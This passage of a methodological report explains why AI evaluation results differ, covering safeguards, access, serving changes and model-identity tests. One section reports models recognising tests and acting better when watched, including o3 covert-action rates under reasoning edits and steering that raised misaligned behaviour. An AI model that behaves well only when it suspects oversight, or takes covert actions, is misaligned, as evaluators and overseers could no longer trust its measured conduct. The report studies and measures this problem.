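In the first row, refusals explain the gap. In the second, they explain less than half of it, and something else made the public version fail 12 tasks that it did try to solve. It may have given vague answers without openly refusing, or a filter may have cut off its output partway through. In the third row, the safeguards-off version was worse at ordinary tasks, which hid part of the effect of refusals. Without the split, refusals could account for anything from 0 to 41 points, with the answered tasks making up the difference.

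Chance could also explain a difference on the answered tasks. If the safeguards-off run in the second row gained 14 of those tasks and lost 2, chance would be an unlikely explanation (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.004). Gaining 4 and losing 4, which is possible in the first row, would be no evidence of a difference on the answered tasks.

A model may also refuse a task on one attempt and try it on the next, so whether a single run puts that task in the answered or refused group depends partly on luck. The team should run each task several times and treat tasks with mixed results as a separate group.

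This check needs very little access. If the developer has already run the same tasks, it only has to send a list of the ones the model solved. The comparison would be less controlled because two teams, possibly using different harnesses, produced the results, but it would show whether the gap lies mainly in the refused tasks.

### When a weaker model answers instead

Refusals are easy to count, but some providers instead pass a blocked request to another model, which can return a wrong answer that looks ordinary. Suppose that in the example a weaker model took the 55 blocked tasks and solved 8 of them. The public score would be 26, the logs might contain no refusals, and an analyst could easily conclude that the evaluated model was less capable than the developer claimed.

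According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has separate filters that flag requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. The customer can choose whether Fable 5 refuses a flagged request or passes it to the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a message when Opus 4.8 is answering, so an evaluator whose harness saves these messages can identify which tasks Opus 4.8 answered.

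*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. The fallback rate varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. If that figure means Opus 4.8 answered every task, a ProgramBench score published for Fable 5 would actually be Opus 4.8's score.

Fallback rates this different also make averages across benchmarks hard to interpret. An outside team's average for Fable 5 would mix the scores of two models in proportions that depend on which benchmarks the team picked. Publishing the fallback rate beside each score would let readers exclude the benchmarks on which Fable 5 produced little of the output.

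### Published comparisons of safeguards on and off

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed the safety reports of leading developers and found that, as of early 2025, few had tested a model both with and without its safeguards. The main exception was OpenAI's report on o1, which compared the two versions in detail on tasks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On the same subjects, Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 but reported no results with full safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

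Outside evaluators at that time, including METR and UK AISI, mostly tested models with their safeguards on. So anyone comparing Anthropic's own weapons results with an outside team's would probably have been comparing two levels of access, even if both reports used the same model name.

The names developers give to a version without safeguards can also mislead. Anthropic didn't specify how often its "low-refusal" version refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests. The team should count refusals in both runs. If the safeguards-off version in the example had refused 10 tasks, its score of 41 would probably understate what the model can do.

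Turning off a filter leaves a model's weights unchanged, but the effects of refusal training are in the weights. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train usefulness and refusal together, so a version from before the refusal training may never have existed. The developer then has to make a helpful-only version, which is a different checkpoint and may differ in skill as well as in willingness to answer.

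A third run can separate the effect of the filters from that of refusal training. The team tests the public version, the same weights with the filters off, and the helpful-only version. The difference between the first two scores measures the effect of the filters, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of refusal training together with any other differences between the checkpoints. The team should also run both checkpoints on harmless tasks that neither refuses. If the helpful-only version scores 5 points lower on those tasks, the developer may have damaged its abilities while removing its refusals.

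Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 form a better matched pair. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that they have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Anthropic found that the two models' scores were broadly comparable in areas where those safeguards did not trigger, and that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 in areas where they did. This matches the first row of the table above, where the gap comes from the blocked tasks. However, this is the developer's own comparison, and "broadly comparable" could include differences of a few points on any one test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* also describes the next pair as one model with and without added filters, so outside teams with access to both versions could repeat the comparison.

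More recently, outside evaluators have had access to versions without safeguards, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters to test. Both evaluators were looking for weaknesses in the filters, not measuring how much the filters lower a score.

Bowen and colleagues treat a result measured with safeguards on as only a lower bound on possible harm, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. A weak model that complies with every dangerous request may still be safe to release, but its compliance is evidence that the same safeguards would not be enough for a stronger model.

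The effect of fine-tuning is harder to interpret than the effect of switching a filter on or off. Training a model on a few hundred worked examples may bring out a skill it already had or teach it a new one, and a higher score is consistent with both. Either way, the result describes a new checkpoint, so it is relevant to the public version mainly if users can also fine-tune the model. In that case, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access.

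### What the evaluator can see

Two teams can watch the same model fail a task and explain the failure differently if only one of them can read the model's reasoning text. If that text shows that the model worked out the right answer and then decided not to give it, the failure is evidence that the model was unwilling to answer. A team that sees only the wrong answer would probably record a lack of skill. Access to the system prompt can settle similar questions, since it may contain an instruction to avoid the subject.

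An evaluation team can test how seeing a model's reasoning text affects verdicts by having two groups of its staff judge the same saved runs, one with the text and one without. Any systematic difference in their verdicts then comes from the reasoning text or from differences between the groups. Swapping the groups' access on a second set of runs would separate those two causes.

Access to token probabilities can reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives the correct letter on a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. Ten attempts would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, but the evaluator can read it directly from the token probabilities after one query. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this kind of access can partly make up for a short evaluation. It works best when the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first,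 the probability of the correct letter may vary with the reasoning, so the evaluator still has to repeat the question.

Developers' internal results can help an outside team notice its own mistakes, but developers vary a lot in how much detail they share. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. An assurance like this is useful, but it doesn't show whether the system failed the same tasks in both evaluations. Full transcripts would let the outside team re-score the developer's runs with its own grader.

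Some questions are very hard to answer with documents and queries alone. One is whether a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could send millions of queries without finding the backdoor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators still need to look inside a model even when they know its training data and specification.

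### Time and query limits

The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had only a week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model, or repeat failed runs. However, a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

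A limit on the number of runs always adds noise, but it lowers the expected score only under some scoring rules. Suppose two teams test a model that has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. If both report the average over attempts, both should get about 10%, however many attempts they make. If they report the share of tasks solved at least once, a team with one attempt per task should still get about 10%, but a team with ten should get 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

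The team that made more attempts per task can check for this effect without running anything new. It picks one attempt per task at random from its logs and recalculates the score. If the score drops to the other team's level, the number of attempts explains the gap.

Rare behaviour is a bigger problem, because too few runs can reverse the conclusion. If a model does something dangerous in 0.5% of runs, a team has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs and a 99% chance in 1,000. A team with 100 runs may therefore report that the behaviour did not occur, while a team with 1,000 runs reports that it did. When a team sees no cases in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. The first team can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, which is consistent with the second team's finding.

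### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently as a result. It matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its user, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would otherwise. According to their developers' reports, several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, speculated in their reasoning about whether they were being tested.

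This can make two sound tests disagree. Let r be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, b₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

measured rate = r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₀

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it recognises a test and 30% when it doesn't. A crude test that it recognises in 80% of runs would give a rate of 14%, and a realistic test that it recognises in 20% of runs would give 26%. Both teams measured correctly, but both rates are below the 30% that the model would show if it never recognised a test.

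To find out whether realism caused a gap, one team should run both tests on the same checkpoint and count how often the model's reasoning text mentions being tested. It can then remove the giveaways from the cruder test, such as placeholder names or evidence that is too convenient, and run it again. These changes should not alter the task, because a more realistic scenario may also give the model a stronger reason to misbehave, and that alone could raise the rate of misbehavior.

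Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't gives weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the model's awareness of being tested but keeps the scenario the same. The model may become suspicious mainly in the least plausible scenarios, where it might have behaved differently anyway.

Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results for covert actions, meaning actions the model hid as it took them.

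| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed reasoning about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted reasoning about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The rate of covert actions moved in the expected direction both times, which is good evidence that recognising a test made o3 behave better. The two starting rates differ by 11 points, so the experiments probably began with different sets of runs. Presumably o3 behaved better in runs where it already suspected a test. Awareness also explains only part of o3's behaviour, since o3 still took covert actions in 18.6% of cases after the researchers inserted the suspicion that it was being tested.

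Editing a model's reasoning may disturb the model in other ways, so a useful control is to remove or insert an irrelevant passage of the same length and see if the rate changes. The experiment also needs more than ordinary query access, because the evaluator has to make the model continue from the edited reasoning.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume a model is always aware it is being tested and that this awareness always affects black-box results. This is a sensible precaution when designing a test of deception, but it doesn't explain a gap between two evaluations. If the model recognises both tests equally often and reacts in the same way, awareness lowers both results and the gap must have another cause. A model can also recognise a mathematics exam and still do its best, in which case awareness doesn't lower the result.

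### Reading and altering activations

Reasoning text reveals a model's awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down. With access to activations, evaluators can look for awareness that the model doesn't mention. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations from contrasting prompts, such as obvious tests and realistic requests, and then apply it to new runs.

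According to Apollo Research, Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. Anthropic found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed. Another method of translating activations into text showed signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Counting mentions in the reasoning text could therefore miss most cases, though the difference between 6.5% and 16% suggests that the rate depends a lot on the method, the runs, or both.

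A probe can raise false alarms, and these matter a great deal when real cases are rare. The usual correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a probe flags 6.5% of runs as ones in which the model silently recognised a test, and it detects 90% of real cases. The true rate of recognition is about 6.2% if the probe's false-alarm rate is 1%, but only about 1.8% if its false-alarm rate is 5%. These error rates are invented, but the same calculation applies to any probe, so an evaluator should publish the probe's detection and false-alarm rates with the result. Measuring them is difficult because nobody has a reliable list of real cases.

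Even a perfect probe would show only that the model represents the idea of a test, not that the idea affected its behaviour. To check for an effect, researchers alter the activations, a technique called steering. They find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the idea of being tested, weaken it as the model runs, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

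Steering can affect more than its target. The direction may also carry related ideas, such as caution or fiction, and a strong enough change in almost any direction can make a model behave oddly. Researchers can repeat the experiment with random directions of the same strength. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the increase came from the disturbance rather than the loss of awareness. Steering also puts the model in a state that may never occur in ordinary use, so the misbehaviour rate under steering isn't necessarily the rate users would see.

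Unequal access to steering can create a gap. A developer that uses steering to weaken a model's awareness of being tested may report more misbehaviour than an outside team that can't. Readers could then wrongly conclude that the outside team was lenient. Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own staff, or an equivalent, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Following this recommendation would make gaps easier to explain, because it removes unequal access as a possible cause.

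The evidence that white-box access improves outside evaluations is still indirect. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which it uncovered harmful abilities and behaviour that ordinary queries had missed, but those studies used models with downloadable weights. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Anthropic's results come from a developer studying its own models. Apollo Research also has an interest, since its business is evaluating models and it would use the access it asks for.

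### Security costs and the limits of access

Deeper access exposes more of what a developer wants to protect. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after it should have ended. An attacker who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards entirely. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design even from its token probabilities.

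The closest historical case began in February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers the files for its LLaMA model, including the weights. Someone then published the whole model on a file-sharing network. But an evaluator who reads activations through the developer's own servers never holds the weights, and so couldn't leak them in that way.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that public records of incidents are limited. Most of their examples involve customers, contractors or criminals. Google supported the report, and developers benefit when access looks dangerous, although the workshops that informed it also included evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that a leak by an evaluator is unlikely and that developers can already provide AL2 access. They propose precautions such as accounts that expire automatically,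 records of everything an evaluator does, and secure rooms on the developer's premises.

These precautions also require developers to provide staff to supervise the access, and some privacy-protecting tools are still too slow for large models. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of secure access for auditors by AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. The pilot is timely because an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. However, an audit of whether a company followed its own procedures may not involve re-running any tests, so the law won't necessarily help explain conflicting scores.

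The case for deeper access is strongest for questions that can be answered only by examining a model's internals, such as whether it hides its awareness of a test, and much weaker for an ordinary gap in scores. A team that suspects refusals caused the gap needs results from the same tasks with safeguards off, and black-box access is enough to get them. If a list of 100 passes and fails would settle the dispute, there is little reason to examine the model's activations.

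More access also doesn't guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make outside evaluations useful now that major AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. The claim in its title holds for comparisons, because an outside team with full white-box access still can't tell why its score differs from the developer's if it runs different tasks under a different harness. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. By that standard, a controlled comparison based on a week of black-box queries can be better evidence about a gap than an uncontrolled one based on a month of unrestricted access.

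Access still limits what evaluators can find out. If a filter blocks a task in every run, they can't learn what the model would have done on it, however carefully they design the evaluation. Even with full access, a result may not apply to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

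## Gaps when the system changed between tests

An outside team can test a different system from the one in the developer's report, even if the developer grants every permission the team asks for. The system's weights, its settings and the machines that run it can all change between two evaluations while its name stays the same.

| What differs | How it can happen | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
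| Checkpoint | The developer tests a pre-release version and then trains it further | A dated identifier, or the developer's confirmation |
| Weights or system prompt, changed silently | The host swaps or compresses the weights, or rewrites the prompt, under the same identifier | Regular monitoring of the endpoint's answers |
| Default settings | Neither team sets the reasoning level, and the provider changes its default | A shift in the number of tokens the model uses per task |
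| Serving fault | A bug damages some answers for a few days or weeks | The provider's incident log, set against the dates of the runs |
| Host | The teams send their queries to different companies | The same tasks run through both hosts |

The first row is the easiest to settle, because a developer can say that the checkpoint changed, as OpenAI did for o3. Unannounced changes are harder to count. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would change between two evaluations run six weeks apart about one time in ten.

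That figure is only a rough guide. The study counted only large jumps, so it probably missed smaller changes. The rate also varied a lot between providers, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change. Some detected changes may be harmless. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the host splits text into tokens.

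Surprisingly, 34 of the 37 suspected changes were on models with downloadable weights. The published weights are fixed, but a host may serve a modified copy. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. An evaluator who suspects a silent change therefore can't count on the host to confirm it.

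### One set of weights on many hosts

Epoch AI found the widest score gaps between providers. It ran several downloadable models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the results for one of these models, GLM-4.6, on 15 providers. The model scored around 80% through Together and through Fireworks' own interface, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

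Much of this gap seems to come from missing answers rather than worse ones. Some providers rejected requests because too many were arriving. Others returned empty or cut-off responses, or enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. A few responses ran past the ten-minute timeout, and occasionally the model repeated itself until it reached the token limit. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as wrong if it still failed. It doesn't normally do this for its published benchmark scores, but here it wanted to measure how much trouble each provider caused.

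A short calculation shows how many answers a host would have to lose. If the model would get 80% right on a perfect host, and a share *f* of its answers go missing at random, then

score = 80% × (1 − f)

A score of 40% requires f = 0.5, so the host would have to lose half the answers. If the logs show errors or cut-off responses for far fewer than half, the host is probably also serving a degraded model.

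The route to a host also matters. Fireworks was among the best providers when Epoch AI called it directly, but calling it through the intermediary OpenRouter led to rejected requests and incomplete answers. Two teams could therefore both report using Fireworks and get very different scores.

Epoch AI also found that providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Results from launch week and from two months later may therefore differ because the host fixed its software in between. This can look like an improvement in the model, although the weights are the same.

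### Serving faults at Anthropic

Developers also make mistakes when they serve their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this worse on 29 August, and the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug came from a faulty setting on 25 August and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third, in a compiler, could drop the most likely next token from the model's options. Anthropic confirmed this in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other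 models.

The damage depended on where a customer sent requests. The first bug affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic at its peak on Amazon's Bedrock service, and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The second and third bugs didn't affect those platforms. An outside team that used Vertex AI at the end of August would almost certainly have tested a Sonnet 4 unaffected by the bugs, while a team that used Anthropic's own interface might not have.

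These percentages limit how much the first bug could have changed a score. If each task takes one request, a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most about 0.8 points, or by no more than 16 in the worst hour. The true loss was probably smaller, because many misrouted requests would still have produced a correct answer. For an agent that makes 50 requests per task, the share of affected tasks could be larger than the share of affected requests. If faults occurred independently, a 0.8% rate would affect about a third of the tasks. But a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so the bug would have affected fewer tasks, with more faulty requests in each.

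Anthropic says its own evaluations missed the problem because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug was also erratic. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

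An evaluator can compare its run dates with the provider's incident log, but should check the log again some weeks later. Anthropic reported on 12 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes of the quality problems, more than five weeks after the first bug began. A team that ran Sonnet 4 in mid-August and checked the log the same day would not have found the explanation.

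### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In other cases, the developer openly supplies a newer checkpoint under the old name, and evaluators have to decide whether the new results show a real change. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

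Anthropic then gave the AI Security Institute a newer checkpoint. The institute reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this checkpoint finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

The conditions the institute describes seem to match. Both evaluations allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the first range still had 32 steps. The May article doesn't say whether the harness was the same. Since the April results were still improving as the model approached its token limit, a harness that wasted fewer tokens could have raised the completion rate without any change in the model.

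A more immediate problem is that the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would arise if the checkpoint made no difference. Randomly dividing the 20 attempts, 9 of which succeeded, into two groups of ten puts three or fewer successes in the first group about 18% of the time. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.37, so these counts alone don't show an improvement. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points.

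At ten attempts per checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 successes for p to fall below 0.05. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence of an improvement. If the institute also made ten attempts at it in April, a test that combines both ranges gives p ≈ 0.07, so an improvement is fairly plausible but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The older checkpoint got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones, so getting past one obstacle could account for much of the change there.

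The number of steps completed would be more informative than the number of finished attacks, because an attempt that stops at step 31 counts as a failure just like one that stops at step 5. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps. An analyst could run a more sensitive test using the number of steps completed in each of the 20 attempts. The institute could check the harness by running an unchanged model alongside the new checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.6 would be a good choice because it averaged 16 steps in April, which leaves plenty of room for its score to rise or fall.

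The institute concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do, which may well be true. The case shows that the name "Claude Mythos Preview" refers to more than one checkpoint, but the completion counts don't show how much better the second checkpoint was.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An evaluator can look for an undisclosed change by comparing answers. Because a model's replies to the same prompt vary, the evaluator has to collect many replies from each endpoint and test whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

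Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical test. They take about 25 prompts, such as the opening of a Wikipedia paragraph to continue, and collect an average of ten completions per prompt from each endpoint. They then line up pairs of completions and count how many positions hold the same character. The test compares three averages:

distance = (similarity within A) + (similarity within B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

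Suppose two completions from endpoint A match at 30% of positions on average, two from endpoint B match at 36%, and one from each match at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.16. If both endpoints served the same system, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether 0.16 could be due to chance, the analyst pools the completions, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the distance between the groups is at least 0.16.

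In simulations, the test detected compressed weights and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77%. It detected every swap between different model families, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models. It had low power to detect weights stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for under a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. One Perplexity endpoint's answers were as far from those of the published weights as Llama-3 8B's are from those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication. Their code and data are public.

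Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive, and they suit different kinds of access.

An evaluator who has the original weights can use the test by Zhu and colleagues (2025), which *DiFR* (2025) summarises. The test takes one completion from the endpoint and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the endpoint's token ranks among those to which the local copy assigns high probability. If the two systems are the same, high and low ranks should be equally common.

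Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of tokens. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities over repeated requests. On small downloadable models, this method could detect even one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

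Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the endpoint sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the endpoint then always returns the same token. They found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints.

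A separate trial monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these. On 29 January 2026, the company started redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. Anyone who evaluated the 7B model through Together AI before and after that date would have compared two models under one name.

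These tied prompts have to be found again for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Its statistical method lets a monitor check results as they come in without the repeated checks causing more false alarms.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simple method that two teams in a dispute could use. It asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies act as a fingerprint. The method sends each of five such prompts to an endpoint 50 times and compares the counts with a stored fingerprint, using a chi-squared test for each prompt and then combining the five p-values. In a close study of four models, it was right more than 99.5% of the time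 when any of 16 models might be answering. An audit of those four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

Each evaluator could send these 250 requests on the day of its run and save the answers. The two evaluators could then compare their fingerprints months later, even if neither endpoint still existed. The comparison would be less sensitive than in the study, where each stored fingerprint came from 5,000 answers, so the evaluators should collect more than 250 answers if they can.

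### What identity tests miss

Detecting a difference doesn't identify its cause. Miao and colleagues found that changing an endpoint's configuration could make it fail the test even when the model was the same, and that the size of this effect varied a lot between models. A new system prompt, a retrieval tool or different weights could each cause a failure. If the auditor has fingerprints of likely substitutes, the method can identify which one fits best, but the true substitute may not be among them.

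A difference between two endpoints may also explain little of the gap in their scores. On HumanEval, a coding test, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Two endpoints can phrase their answers differently but solve the same problems, so an evaluator who finds a difference still has to run the disputed tasks on both.

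Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. In early August, a fault at Anthropic affected 0.8% of requests. A fault that rare would affect about two of Miao and colleagues' 250 answers, too few for any test to distinguish from chance. Methods that examine only the first token can miss a change that makes answers shorter. Miao and colleagues turn off the model's reasoning where they can, so their method could miss a change in the default reasoning level, which might matter a great deal on hard tasks.

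A host could also cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model, or that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine model. In the second case, the test and the evaluation could both look normal while ordinary users get the cheaper model. Mixing test prompts with ordinary requests makes this kind of cheating harder.

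Evaluators also need a trusted reference, which for a closed model is usually the developer's own endpoint. With that reference, the test can show that a reseller's endpoint differs from the developer's, but not that the developer still serves the checkpoint it evaluated. Saved answers from the first evaluation are the best available reference for checking this.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Even when a model is known to have changed, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it has become less capable. The best-known dispute about this followed *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered separately. Accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from about 98% to about 2%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

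Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. Neither version was working out the answer. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both would have scored about 50%, and the apparent collapse in accuracy would have disappeared.

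The study also reported that far less of the June version's code would run. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and that the grader tried to run the marks along with the code. Removing the marks first would have let the grader test only the code.

Both results were real changes in behaviour, meaning what the model does when it receives a particular prompt. Capability is what the model can do when someone finds a suitable way to ask. A change in behaviour can still matter, because software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working. But a claim about lost capability needs more evidence. The evaluator should try several prompts on both versions, re-score the saved answers with a more tolerant grader, and check that a model can't get a high score by always giving the same answer.

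### Separating a new system from a new test

The test has often changed along with the system. Suppose a model scores 52 on the old test, and a year later a newer version scores 61 on a revised one. The 9-point difference could come from the model, the test, or both.

The best remedy is to run the old version of the system on the new test. If it scores 57, the change in the test accounts for 5 points of the gap and the newer version of the system for the other 4. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8, or less if the analyst compares the two versions task by task. This works only if the developer has kept the old checkpoint and everything served with it.

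A second remedy is to run a fixed set of anchor tasks in both rounds with the same harness, budget and grader. Any change in scores on these tasks beyond chance then comes from the system. The AI Security Institute does something similar with its shorter cyber tasks. It still limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, although it knows that this understates what they can do.

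Anchor tasks become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt, even with that limit, so a better checkpoint couldn't have scored higher on them. An evaluator should choose enough tasks that the old version solves only some of the time. If 15% of the outcomes change between runs, 40 anchor tasks with one attempt each can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. The evaluator also has to store copies of any software packages and web pages the tasks depend on, or the tasks themselves will change.

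If the old version is gone and the tests share no tasks, the evaluator can run a control model through both. Suppose the control scores 40 on the old test and 46 on the new one. Its weights haven't changed, so the new test seems to be about 6 points easier. Subtracting that from the target's gain leaves

(61 − 52) − (46 − 40) = 3 points for the system

Economists call this a difference in differences. It uses four scores, and the errors of all four add up:

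√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −5 to +11 points. The newer version could be somewhat worse than the old one or much better. With an error this large, the comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more.

More control models reduce the error a little, to about 3.2 points with four of them. It can't fall below 2.8 points however many there are, because the target's own two scores still have errors. More attempts on the target reduce those errors.

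The calculation also assumes that the target and the control respond equally to the new test, and the standard error doesn't account for any difference in their responses. For example, the institute reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. An older control would therefore gain less than the target from a larger budget, and the calculation would count the difference as an effect of the target's newer weights. Repairs to broken tasks can have the same effect. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, one system gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted, more than twice the 3 points in question here.

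The assumption is weakest when the two models have very different scores. Suppose the target had instead gone from 90 to 93 while the control went from 40 to 46. Subtracting the control's gain from the target's gives −3, which suggests the new version is worse. But a model at 90 has little room to rise. If the new test raises both models' log-odds of success by the same amount, the old target would have reached only about 92, and the new version is 1 point better. Because the new version can look better or worse depending on the scale, the evaluator should choose a control whose score is close to the target's. Using several controls with similar scores also shows how much responses to the new test vary. If four controls gain 2, 6, 7 and 9 points, a residual of 3 is weak evidence that the versions differ.

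The control also has to stay unchanged, so the evaluator should keep its own copy of the control model's weights and run it with the same software both times. Using a downloadable model on a commercial host isn't a safe choice, as the silent changes above show.

### Tasks published between the tests

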